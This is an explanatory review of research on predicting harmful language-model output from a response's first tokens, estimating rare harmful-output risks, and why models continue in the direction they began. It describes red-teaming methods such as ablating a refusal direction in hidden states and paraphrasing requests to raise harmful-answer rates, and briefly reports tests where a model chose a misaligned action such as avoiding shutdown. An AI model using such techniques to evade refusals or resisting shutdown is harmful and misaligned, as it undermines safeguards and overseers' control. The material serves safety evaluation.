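# Predicting Harmful Model Output from Its First Tokens, and How Harmful Text Builds on Itself

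## What does it mean for a response to become riskier as it is written?

A large language model writes a response one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and a model's vocabulary typically holds tens of thousands of them. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the response so far. The software running the model picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the response, and repeats the process without changing earlier tokens. Each token alters the probabilities of the tokens after it, and a response can open with several harmless sentences and still end up giving dangerous instructions. At any point, we can ask how likely the response is to end in harm and how the last token changed that likelihood.

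### Prefixes, refusals and judges

The prefix is the prompt together with the part of the response that exists so far. A continuation is any text the model might write after it. If x is the prompt and y_1, y_2 and so on are the tokens of the response, the probability of a whole response is a product, with one factor for each token:

p(y_1, …, y_T | x) = p(y_1 | x) × p(y_2 | x, y_1) × … × p(y_T | x, y_1, …, y_T−1)

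*Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) treats generation as a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the present one. The states are the prefixes, and no information is lost because each prefix contains its own history. The chain can be pictured as a tree with the prompt at the root, a branch for every possible next token, and a finished response at the end of every path. With a vocabulary of V tokens and a limit of L tokens, there are up to V^L paths, far too many to list.

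How the software picks the next token also matters. At temperature 1, it picks tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities. Lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens more strongly. Greedy decoding, the limiting case, always picks the most likely token, so each prompt has exactly one response.

*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) summarises how developers usually train models to avoid harmful responses. They first fine-tune the model on example answers, then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers people prefer. A model trained this way often refuses dangerous requests, but the training still leaves some probability on the other branches of the tree. Kapoor and colleagues gave four small open models 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test collection, without trying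 to trick them. Under greedy decoding, all four models refused every request. The researchers then added up the probability of the harmful continuations among the likelier branches. It came to 0.004 for two Qwen2.5 models and 0.211 for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. By this count, sampling from the Mistral model would produce a harmful continuation about one time in five. The count leaves out unlikely branches, so the full figures can only be higher, provided the labels are right.

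The judge is the person or classifier that labels a finished response harmful or harmless, and judges disagree a good deal. *ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested several judges on 1,000 responses from a labelled public dataset. Of the responses that the dataset labels harmless, DeepSeek-R1 called 49% harmful, GPT-5 41% and Gemini 3 Pro 39%. A classifier that the researchers had trained for the task called 6% harmful. The dataset's labels are also only one judge's opinion, so these figures measure disagreement more than error.

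### Future risk

The central quantity is the future risk after k tokens:

R_k = P(the judge labels the finished response harmful | prompt, first k tokens)

Before the first token, the risk is R_0, the risk of the prompt. After the last token, it is either 0 or 1, because the response is complete. The term comes from *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026), which defines it slightly more broadly as the expected harmfulness of the continuations, scored by a judge that may give any value between 0 and 1. Huang and colleagues refer to the safety risk of the current generation state. Einbinder and colleagues use the complement, 1 − R_k, which is the probability of a safe ending.

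Future risk depends on the text, the model that continues it, and the temperature. The gap between the Qwen and Mistral models suggests the dependence on the model. Kavumba and colleagues also allow a mixture of several models to write the continuations, and the risk under that mixture may differ from the risk under any one of the models. Under greedy decoding the rest of the response is already fixed, so R_k is 0 or 1 at every prefix, including the bare prompt. With the same prompts and judge, the Mistral model's risk on those 100 requests was zero under greedy decoding and at least 0.211 when it sampled from its own probabilities.

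The length limit matters because a response that is cut off early may never reach its harmful part. Huang and colleagues estimate the risk by sampling continuations of at most 512 tokens, so a continuation that would have begun a harmful recipe at token 600 counts as harmless. The choice of judge also changes the estimate. If all of a prefix's continuations resembled the responses labeled harmless in the dataset above, its future risk would be about 6% with the purpose-built classifier and close to 50% with DeepSeek-R1. A risk estimate therefore means little unless it is reported with the model, temperature, length limit and judge used to produce it.

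### What future risk is not

The prompt's risk is a single number that covers all the responses the model might give, and it is fixed before the model writes anything. Future risk covers only the responses still possible after a particular beginning. A prompt with a risk of 2% can have one beginning with a future risk of 80% and another with a future risk of zero.

Many monitoring systems look for harm already present in the text, a task called boundary detection. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), for example, presents a classifier that outputs, at every token, the probability that the response so far is unsafe. Even this judgement depends on the prompt, since "Sure, here is the recipe" may introduce a recipe for a cake or a poison. Forecasting means estimating how the finished response will turn out. Kavumba and colleagues illustrate the difference with an opening about building a bomb that breaks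 off at "first you must". A boundary detector may pass this text because it contains no instruction yet, but its future risk is high if most continuations would supply one.

The two quantities become equal once harm has appeared, at least if the judge regards it as irrevocable. The algorithm in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) treats harm this way as it searches the tree for harmful branches. When a partial response is already harmful, the algorithm stops extending that branch and adds the branch's whole probability to the total, whatever might have followed, which amounts to setting R_k to 1. The risk could be somewhat lower if the judge reads the complete response and gives credit for a later retraction.

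Future risk can also fall, unlike the streaming score in *TRACE* (2026), which combines a small hazard at each token into a running total that cannot decrease. If a response starts to comply and then turns into a refusal, the future risk drops towards zero, while the running total stays where it was.

Most harmful responses begin with text that is not yet harmful. In *Kelp* (2025), which introduces another monitoring system, a language model marked the first harmful word of each sample. That word was among the first ten positions in only 1.25% of the samples. The label of a finished response is a poor guide to its early tokens. Kavumba and colleagues point out that if every prefix inherited that label, openings such as "I" or "The" would count as unsafe whenever a harmful response started with them.

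### Cascades

A cascade is a response that starts with low future risk but ends up harmful because its earlier tokens made harmful later ones more likely. "Cascade risk" is not a settled term for this. *Language Model Cascades* (2024), for instance, uses "cascade" to mean a system in which a small model passes some inputs to a larger one.

The word "because" in the definition excludes cases where harm doesn't depend on the earlier text. Suppose a model writes twenty sentences, each with a 0.1% chance of being harmful regardless of what the others contain. The risk of the prompt is 1 − 0.999^20, or about 2%. The risk falls slightly with each harmless sentence, since fewer remain that could be harmful, and is just under 1% after ten. In about one response out of fifty, a harmful sentence appears and the risk jumps to 100%. Reading ten harmless opening sentences wouldn't help anyone predict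 this, because they have no effect on the sentences that follow. In a cascade, the earlier text affects whether later text is harmful, so it provides a basis for forecasting harm.

### A worked example

For another prompt with a risk of 2%, the risk might depend on how the response begins. The model has a 90% chance of writing an opening that lowers the risk to zero, and a 10% chance of writing one that raises it to 20%, perhaps by accepting a premise of the question that the other openings decline. After the riskier opening, the model's next choice has a 25% chance of raising the risk to 80% and a 75% chance of lowering it to zero.

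Of 1,000 responses, about 100 take the risky opening, 25 of those reach a risk of 80%, and 20 end up harmful. Those 20 are 2% of all responses and 20% of the ones with the risky opening, so the figures are consistent. The table shows how the risk changes over the course of the response. Its last two columns are used later, and in them Var means variance and E means the average over all responses.

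| Point in the response | Possible risks and their shares | Average risk | Var(R_k) | E[R_k(1 − R_k)] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 2% (all) | 2% | 0 | 0.0196 |
| After the opening | 0 (90%), 20% (10%) | 2% | 0.0036 | 0.0160 |
| After the next choice | 0 (97.5%), 80% (2.5%) | 2% | 0.0156 | 0.0040 |
| Finished | 0 (98%), 100% (2%) | 2% | 0.0196 | 0 |

The average risk is the same in every row, and this is no accident of the numbers. The probability of a harmful ending after k tokens is the sum, over every possible next token, of the probability of that token times the risk once the model has written it. In symbols:

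R_k = E[R_k+1 | prompt, first k tokens]

A sequence with this property is a martingale. Aldous (2013), in *Using Prediction Market Data to Illustrate Undergraduate Probability*, explains the idea through gambling. A player who makes only fair bets may win or lose each time, but the player's expected fortune after the next bet equals their present fortune. Aldous also notes that the conditional probabilities of any event form a martingale as information accumulates. In a response, the event is a harmful ending and the new information is the next token.

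So risk does not rise on average as a model writes. It rises in a few responses and falls in the rest. This is consistent with the observation that harmful responses grow steadily riskier, because that observation covers only responses selected for ending in harm. In the example, the risk in responses that end harmful goes from 2% to 20% to 80% to 100% every time, while the risk in those that end harmless averages 2%, then 1.6%, then 0.4%, then zero. A plot of only the harmful responses will show risk climbing from its starting value to 100%. The same would happen with the twenty independent sentences above, where there is no cascade, so a rising curve of this sort is weak evidence that harmful text builds on itself.

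### How often risk can become high

The martingale property limits how many responses can ever look dangerous. For any level c above zero,

P(the risk ever reaches c) ≤ R_0 / c

The proof uses an observer who follows a response and stops when the risk first reaches c, or at the end if it never does. By the optional sampling theorem, which Aldous states for fair bets, the average risk at the moment of stopping is still R_0. Responses that reached c have a risk of at least c at that moment, and the others have a risk of at least zero. So R_0 is at least c times the share of responses that reached c. The general form of this result is Ville's inequality.

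For a level of 80%, the bound is 2% divided by 0.8, or 2.5%. The example meets it exactly because the risk reaches exactly 80% and every response that never reaches that level ends harmless. For a level of 50%, the bound is 4%, but the true share is still 2.5% because the risk in the example jumps from below 50% to above it. In the extreme case, given by Augenblick and Rabin (2019) in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, someone who revises beliefs correctly can go from 5% to 100% only 5% of the time.

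Read the other way round, the bound concerns false alarms. If a response has reached a risk of at least c, then by definition it ends harmful with a probability of at least c. Some responses reach a high risk and still end well, and Einbinder and colleagues derived a limit on these. For a single prompt, the share of harmless responses whose risk ever reaches c is at most

((1 − c) / c) × (R_0 / (1 − R_0))

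In the example, with c at 80%, this comes to 0.51%, which matches the true share because 5 of the 980 harmless responses reach a risk of 80%. Einbinder and colleagues use the result to control how often a safety filter interferes with a response that would have been harmless. If the true risks were known, a high threshold would produce few false alarms on a low-risk prompt.

### How much a prefix can reveal

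The same property settles how well anyone could forecast the outcome from the first k tokens. Write p for R_0, and give each finished response the value 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it is not. The variance of this value is p(1 − p), which measures the uncertainty before the model writes anything. It splits into two parts:

p(1 − p) = Var(R_k) + E[R_k(1 − R_k)]

Var(R_k) measures how much the risk varies across beginnings of k tokens. It is zero when every beginning leaves the risk at p, and it grows as the beginnings separate into dangerous and safe ones. The other term is the average uncertainty that remains once the first k tokens are known. In the table, the two terms always add up to 0.0196. The remaining uncertainty is 0.0160 after the opening and 0.0040 after the next choice.

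The remaining uncertainty has a practical meaning. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between a predicted probability and its target, here the actual outcome, and lower is better. If a forecaster states the probability f for a given prefix, the expected squared error for that prefix is

(f − R_k)² + R_k(1 − R_k)

The best choice is f = R_k, which removes the first term and leaves the other unchanged. The smallest average Brier score over all prefixes that any forecast of the outcome from the prompt and the first k tokens can reach is therefore E[R_k(1 − R_k)]. In the example, no method can score below 0.0160 after the opening, because the outcome still depends on tokens the model has not yet generated.

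In this example, the low base rate also gives excellent scores to forecasts that ignore the text of the response. Predicting zero risk for every response gets a Brier score of 0.0200, and always predicting 2% gets 0.0196. A perfect forecast after the opening improves on these scores by less than 0.005. A Brier score is therefore not much evidence of skill until it is compared with the score of a constant forecast.

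The Brier score also depends on what the prediction is compared with. Huang and colleagues compare it with the share of sixteen sampled continuations that the judge labels harmful. Averaging over sixteen continuations removes most of the randomness in a single outcome, so the floor on the score is a sixteenth of what it would be with one continuation. Their score measures how closely a predictor matches the estimated risk, and it can be close to zero even when a continuation is as likely to be harmful as not.

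Augenblick and Rabin add up the squared changes in a person's belief and prove that, for correct beliefs, the expected total equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, p(1 − p). In one of their examples, a person estimates the probability that two tosses of a fair coin will both be heads. The estimate starts at 25%, with an uncertainty of 3/16. If the first toss is heads, it moves to 50% and then to 100% or zero, for a total movement of 5/16. If the first toss is tails, it falls to zero, for a total of 1/16. The average is 3/16, the same as the initial uncertainty. In the example of the risky prompt, the expected squared movement is 0.0036 at the opening, 0.0120 at the next choice and 0.0040 from there to the end, which again adds up to 0.0196. The theorem doesn't determine when the movement happens, so experiments are needed to find out whether the risk of real responses rises gradually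 or jumps at single tokens.

### When the rules hold

All of this assumes that the model keeps sampling as the definition states and nobody intervenes. If an operator changes the temperature halfway through, or a user edits the text, the rest of the response follows a different process with a different risk. Safety filters deliberately change the process too. The method of Einbinder and colleagues removes every next token that would push the probability of a safe ending below a threshold. They prove that, with exact probabilities, this filter never lowers the chance of a safe ending at any reachable prefix, so a future risk computed for the unfiltered model either matches or overstates the risk under the filter.

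The rules hold for the true risk, which nobody can observe. Einbinder and colleagues warn that a learned estimate may break the martingale property, and that their guarantee about false alarms may then fail, so they set their threshold using a separate collection of safe responses. Augenblick and Rabin's work suggests a check that does not require knowing the true risk. Probabilities that keep swinging without settling move more than correct probabilities should. When they applied their test to more than three thousand people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events, the forecasts moved about 20% too much on average. The same calculation applies to a monitor that outputs a new risk estimate after every token.

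## How often does a harmless request or opening end in harmful text?

The worked example in the previous section used a prompt with a 2% risk of a harmful response. Researchers first measured real risks of this kind on a large scale in 2020, using models without safety training and counting rude or hateful text as harm. Safety-trained models respond harmfully to harmless requests much less often, so a few hundred samples may contain no harmful responses. Measuring the risk then requires rare-event statistics.

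### Toxic endings to ordinary sentences

For *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues collected about 100,000 sentence openings to see how often language models continue them with toxic text. They took sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and scored each one with Perspective API, a Google service that rates the toxicity of text from 0 to 1. Perspective defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. This is a milder harm than something such as instructions for making a weapon. The researchers drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scale, cut each sentence in half and used the first half as a prompt. About 77,000 of these openings scored below 0.5, which the researchers counted as non-toxic.

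The tests covered GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3 and two settings of the CTRL model. All were base models, trained to predict text but not trained further to behave well. Each wrote continuations of up to 20 tokens.

One of their measures is expected maximum toxicity, the average score of the most toxic text in a set of n. To estimate it, the researchers had each model generate 10,000 short texts without a prompt. They drew n texts at random, noted the highest score, repeated the draw 1,000 times and averaged the results. For GPT-2, the expected maximum was 0.65 with n = 100. All five models passed 0.5 within 100 texts, and most passed 0.9 within 1,000.

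The expected maximum rises with n, so it can be high even when the typical text is not toxic. With no prompt, GPT-2 had a 33% chance of producing at least one toxic text in 25. If the texts are independent and each is toxic with probability q, then 1 − (1 − q)^25 = 0.33, so q is about 1.6%.

The figure was higher with non-toxic openings, 48% of which led GPT-2 to write at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries. Its expected maximum toxicity for these openings was 0.51. The other four models ranged from 44% to 60%. For toxic openings, GPT-2's figure was 88%. Some openings led every model to write highly toxic text. Those that looked innocent tended to contain an opening quotation mark or the start of a set phrase, such as "full of". Blocking a list of swearwords and slurs lowered GPT-2's 48% only to 43%, while further training on non-toxic text lowered it to 23%.

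The 48% probably overstates the risk of ordinary openings because of how the researchers chose the sentences. Half of the complete sentences scored at least 0.5, but only 22% of the openings did. More than a third of the non-toxic openings must therefore be the first halves of toxic sentences. By comparison, only about 2% of the documents in the source collection were toxic. The experiment still shows that a model can turn toxic after harmless words.

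Perspective, the scorer, also makes errors. Gehman and colleagues cite evidence that toxicity detectors rely too much on swearwords and overrate the toxicity of text that is in African American English or mentions a minority identity, such as "I'm a gay man". When three of the researchers judged 100 GPT-2 texts, they agreed with Perspective 80% of the time, compared with 88% for documents written by people. Such errors can especially distort expected maximum toxicity, because it uses only the highest score in each set, and that score may come from a harmless text rated too high.

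*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes Perspective API as the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement. The service will shut down after December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Researchers will then have no way to score new models on the same scale as the old ones.

### What safety training changes

In *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026) used Perspective to score the toxicity of text from seven open models, including two base models and versions of them tuned to follow instructions. On non-toxic prompts, the toxicity figure was 20.3% for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and 2.6% for the tuned version. For Mistral 7B, it was 21.7% for the base version and 4.7% for the tuned version. On toxic prompts, the figures for the tuned versions were still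 high, at 63% for Llama and 79% for Mistral.

These percentages can't be compared with GPT-2's 48%, because Zhang and colleagues describe their measure as an average toxicity score but also interpret it as a frequency, and they do not state how many continuations they sampled for each prompt. The drop within each pair is better evidence, since both versions were tested with the same prompts and scorer. It suggests that tuning removes most toxic continuations of harmless text in small models from 2023 and 2024, but it doesn't show how the largest current models would do. Newer tests often leave out harmless openings. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), for instance, tests reasoning models on 1,200 prompts from the toxic part of the 2020 collection.

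### One prompt many times, or many prompts once

The 48% for GPT-2 is the share of prompts that led to toxic text at least once in 25 tries, so it doesn't give the chance that a single continuation is toxic. That chance could be about 2.6% if every prompt carried the same risk, or 48% if 48% of the prompts always led to toxic text and the rest never did.

The risk of one prompt is R_0 as defined earlier, here written p. If someone samples n responses to that prompt, the chance that at least one is harmful is

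1 − (1 − p)^n

The average risk is the mean of p over all prompts people send. Multiplying it by the number of prompts gives the expected number of harmful responses. The table compares two imaginary models, both with an average risk of 1 in 10,000.

| | Model A: every prompt has a risk of 1 in 10,000 | Model B: one prompt in 10,000 always ends in harm, the rest never do |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses expected from a million different prompts | 100 | 100 |
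| Chance of harm when a typical prompt is tried once | 0.01% | 0 |
| Chance of harm when a typical prompt is tried 10,000 times | 63% | 0 |

A company that counts harmful responses in its traffic would see no difference between the models. Blocking the few bad prompts would make model B safe but wouldn't help with model A, where anyone who resampled enough times would probably get a harmful response. Harmful responses are so rare that even an accurate alarm would mostly go off for harmless ones.

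### Why plain sampling fails

The simplest way to estimate a prompt's risk is to sample responses and calculate the fraction that are harmful. If the risk is 1 in 10,000, the chance that 500 samples include no harmful response is 0.9999^500, or about 95%, and the estimate is then zero. Most of the remaining 5% of experiments find exactly one harmful response and give an estimate of 0.2%, which is twenty times too high. The estimates are correct on average, but no single experiment of this size can come close to the true value.

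If 500 sampled responses to a prompt are all harmless, that only rules out, with 95% confidence, a risk above about 0.6%. The relative standard error of the estimated risk is roughly 1/√(np), where n is the number of samples and p is the true risk. If the true risk is 1 in 10,000, the error is about 450% with 500 samples, and reducing it to 10% would take around a million samples for that one prompt.

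Wu and Hilton (2024) had earlier stated the problem in general terms in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. If an event has a probability far below 1/n, the average over n samples is almost always zero, so it cannot distinguish a probability of 10^−10 from one of 10^−20. Their experiments use greedy decoding, so only the input is random. They drew random inputs from eight distributions, such as strings of English words, and measured how often a small model would output a particular token. To get reference values, they ran about 4.3 billion inputs for each model and distribution. They then chose tokens with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5 and gave each estimation method only about 65,000 runs of the model.

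Two kinds of method beat plain sampling. Importance sampling draws inputs that are more likely to produce the token, then corrects the estimate for that bias. Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to the model's internal numbers or output scores and uses the tail to estimate the probability of the rare event. One version splits each internal vector into two parts and treats the parts as independent. It then pairs every first part with every second part, which turns n real samples into n² artificial ones. Importance sampling was more accurate in these tests, but it depends on finding inputs that trigger the event. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because it can give an estimate even when that search fails.

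In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) study the risk that a single prompt will produce harmful output over repeated samples. They first measured this by brute force, sampling 10,000 responses at temperature 1 to each of 313 plainly harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test collection. They did not try to trick the model. The table shows how many requests got a harmful answer, according to a classifier trained for the purpose.

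| Model | Harmful answer under greedy decoding | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column is sensitive to mistakes by the judge. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, at random, would report harm for 63% of requests even if the model never produced harmful text. Olmo's total of 17.9% means the judge made random errors of this kind on at most about 2 in 100,000 of its responses. But the judge may make more errors on other models' responses, so part of the gap between models could come from judge errors.

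### Importance sampling with a less safe model

Angell and colleagues avoid sampling 10,000 responses for every request by sampling from a less safe variant of the model and correcting for the difference. Their procedure for harmful requests has four steps.

1. They build the variant by changing the model's hidden states, the vectors of numbers it computes at each layer and token. They compare the average hidden states for harmful and harmless requests to find a direction associated with refusal, then remove part of that direction as the model writes. The variant refuses less often.
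2. They keep the variant close to the original, or target, model. At each token they can mix the probabilities of the two models, and after a set number of tokens they can hand the rest of the response over to the target model. They choose the strength of the change, the mixture and the switching point using 10% of the requests.
3. They sample responses from the resulting model, the proposal model, and have the judge label each one.
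4. They multiply each label by a weight, the probability of that response under the target model divided by its probability under the proposal model, and average the results.

If c is the prompt, x_1 to x_k are the sampled responses, p is the target model, q is the proposal model and h is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one, the estimate is

(1/k) × Σ [p(x_i | c) / q(x_i | c)] × h(x_i)

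The weights cancel the oversampling. A response that the proposal model writes a thousand times as often as the target model counts for a thousandth as much. On average, the estimate equals the true risk, provided the proposal model gives some probability to every response that the target model could write. Each weight is easy to compute from the two models' token probabilities, and tokens after the switch to the target model contribute a factor of 1.

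Suppose the target model's risk is 1 in 10,000 and half of the proposal model's responses are harmful. In the ideal case, every harmful response has the same weight, 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. Of 500 samples, about 250 are harmful, and the estimate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500, or 0.0001. The standard error is about 4.5% of the risk, a hundredth of what it would be under plain sampling.

Real weights are much less even, and the gain is smaller. Angell and colleagues report that their estimates match those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples can be enough for risks of around 1 in 10,000. The brute-force estimates they compare against are unreliable at that level. For a prompt with this risk, 10,000 brute-force samples contain one harmful response on average, but about 37% of the time they contain none. The comparison also leaves out prompts for which brute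 force found no harmful responses. The accuracy claim is better supported for risks of 1 in 1,000 and above. Some of the published estimates are as low as 5 × 10^−12, which is far too low to confirm by brute-force sampling.

The method is unreliable when the proposal model rarely produces some kinds of harmful answer that the target model gives. If half of the target model's risk comes from answers in a style that the proposal model produces only once in 10,000 samples, a run of 500 samples will usually contain none of them and give an estimate near half the true risk. A rare run that does contain one will give an estimate that is far too high, because that answer will have a very large weight. Making the proposal model more harmful does not solve this, because it also makes the model less like the target. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which outsiders don't have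 for most commercial models. Errors by the judge also affect the estimate, and the experiments cover only single responses from models that don't write out their reasoning first.

An estimate of the risk from one prompt may not hold when the same request is reworded. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, and the estimated risk often changed by several orders of magnitude with the wording. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated risk rose from about 1 in 8 million for the original to 28% for the worst paraphrase. Plain sampling on 100 of the requests, with 100 samples each, supported the general pattern. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 11% of the originals and 61% of the worst paraphrases.

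The researchers also tried harmless but leading questions, 20 for each of two faults: sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (inventing facts). One was about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, which does not exist. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer fault. The researchers note that a typical harmless prompt has a negligible chance of producing either fault, so brute force would have found too few cases to check the estimates. The test therefore does not show how often everyday requests end badly.

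### From a small test to deployment

A developer may test a thousand prompts and then release a model that receives billions, some of which will be far riskier than any in the test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how risky the worst of those billions will be. They measure the probability, however small, that each test prompt produces the unwanted behaviour, and extrapolate from the ten highest values.

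Let Q(n) be the risk that only one prompt in n exceeds. It serves as a forecast of the worst risk among n prompts. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record values such as the highest flood in a century, suggests that for many distributions the top of the range follows a simple curve:

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−g)

The constants C and g come from fitting a straight line to the ten highest values on transformed scales. Suppose the worst risk is 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) among 100 prompts and 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) among 1,000 prompts. The exponent has been multiplied by 0.75. If the pattern holds, each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies it by 0.75 again, giving −2.25 and then about −1.69. The forecast worst risk is therefore 0.56% among 10,000 prompts and 2.1% among 100,000, although no test prompt had a risk above 0.1%.

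Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model generated up to 100,000 requests for each substance, and the researchers used small subsets to forecast the worst risk in larger ones. In most of these tests they measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes a single run of the model. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

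Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, but some were so far off that the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fits a log-normal-type curve to all the test prompts did worse, with an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method based on the ten highest values. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high because they make a model look safer than it is.

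A fixed sentence is a poor stand-in for harm because a model can give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 requests and looked for a telling keyword. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, and the forecasts were right three times out of four about when the worst risk would exceed 50%. The keyword could still appear in a useless answer, but it is a better measure of harm than a fixed sentence.

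In another experiment, researchers generated 100,000 harmless system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one answer was a misaligned action, such as avoiding a shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of choosing that answer were off by 0.05 on average. When no test prompt had raised this probability above 50%, the error rose to 0.14, only slightly better than the simpler method's 0.18. Choosing between two written options may also be a poor guide to what a model would do in open-ended work.

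A low worst risk doesn't make a deployment safe. If the model answers n prompts once each, with risks p_1 to p_n, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2) × … × (1 − p_n)

If each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing harmful text, the chance that at least one does is 63%, even though no single prompt looks dangerous. Jones and colleagues found the same effect in their data. Their forecasts of this combined risk, when based on 1,000 requests, were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average.

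The method assumes that prompts in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the test. Attackers who adapt to the model's answers break this assumption, as do users who find new uses for the model. The fit also depends on only ten values, which can vary a lot from one test set to another. The largest extrapolations covered a factor of a thousand, but going from a thousand test prompts to a billion real ones would require a factor of a million.

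Angell and colleagues suggest replacing the fixed sentence with their own risk estimates. They used 30% of their paraphrased requests to predict the chance of a very risky prompt among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. This task was easier because the second set was only about twice as large as the first. If they split the paraphrases at random, as their description suggests, nearly every request in the second set also appeared in the first with different wording.

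OpenAI estimates the average risk on real traffic more directly. It takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last response and has a new model write a replacement. The company uses the share of bad replacements to predict how often the new model will misbehave after release, and can then check the prediction. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports results for GPT-5.4. For categories of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts.

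These conversations include the everyday requests that most safety tests leave out, but the method still relies on counting cases, so it can miss rare behaviours. The blog article *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026) puts the method's detection limit at one case in 200,000 messages. Among a billion daily messages, a behaviour just below that limit would still occur almost 5,000 times.

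## Why does a model carry on in the direction it has begun?

In a cascade, harmless text early in a response makes harmful text later more likely. Language models are prone to this kind of influence because training rewards them for continuing a text in keeping with its beginning. Most experiments on the subject deal with repeated sentences, wrong facts and slips in simple tasks, and far fewer with harmful text.

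### The text so far as evidence

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token of existing text. For a text with tokens x_1, x_2 and so on, training minimises

−Σ log P(x_t | x_1, …, x_t−1)

The sum is small when the model gives a high probability to each token that comes next in the training text. *From Architecture to Output* (Sadi, Tasin and Naeem, 2026) points out that every term rewards agreement with that text and none measures whether it is true. The terms also don't measure whether the text is harmful.

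To predict well, a model has to use the beginning of a text as evidence about the rest. Suppose 2% of the comments on a website are hostile rants, and sneers make up 30% of the sentences in rants and 1% of the sentences in other comments. If a comment opens with a sneer, the probability that it is a rant rises from 2% to 38%. If the second sentence is also a sneer, the probability rises to 95%, and more sneers are likely to follow.

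When a model generates text, a sneer that it happened to sample changes the later probabilities just as much as one that a person wrote. Self-conditioning is this effect of a model's own earlier output on what it writes next. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for the case in which a model's mistakes make further mistakes more likely.

Self-conditioning does not necessarily make a model worse on average. If a model had learned the website's comments perfectly and sampled at temperature 1, it would write rants 2% of the time, as people do, and those rants would contain a disproportionate share of the sneers. Problems arise when the model's output contains faults that are rare in the training text, or when the sampling method favours some continuations too strongly.

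The architecture also affects how closely a model follows its context. Sadi and colleagues compared Pythia and Mamba, two families of models trained on the same text with the same objective. Pythia uses attention, which lets the computation at each token draw directly on all earlier tokens, while Mamba carries forward a compressed summary of them. The researchers placed a false statement among true ones, for example that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and then asked the models about it. The largest Pythia model repeated the falsehood in 650 of 666 tests, and the matching Mamba model in 566. At 1.4 billion parameters, with the longer texts, Pythia repeated it 96% of the time and Mamba 29%. The prompt's worked examples asked for answers from the text alone, so repeating the falsehood was a reasonable response, but the two architectures still differed widely in how often they did so.

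### Repetition loops

Repeated sentences show self-conditioning in its simplest form. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) gave a 750-million-parameter model the same sentence up to 100 times in a row and recorded the probability of each token in every copy. More than 90% of the tokens were more probable in the second copy than in the first. The probabilities kept rising with further copies, then levelled off. This happened with sentences from books and Wikipedia, and even with strings of random words.

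Sentences that started out more probable gained probability faster as they were repeated. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, so it tends to produce the sentences most likely to repeat, and it cannot leave the loop once it starts. Sampling produces less probable sentences and can leave a loop by chance.

Only about 0.02% of the sentences in the model's training text repeat the one before, so the model can't have learned to repeat itself by imitation. Xu and colleagues suggest that it learns to copy whatever followed the same words last time, a shortcut that works well for names and set phrases. When they trained it further with a penalty on repeated sentences, repetition became much rarer and the model's predictions of ordinary text got no worse.

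*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) describes the same effect in small models that issue commands to other software. The paper reports that these models often repeat a command that has just failed, and that shortening the error message makes no measurable difference. Replacing the exact text of the failed command with a description of the failure lowered the log-probability of a repeat by about 13.2, making a repeat more than 500,000 times less likely. Under greedy decoding, the repeats stopped in every model tested.

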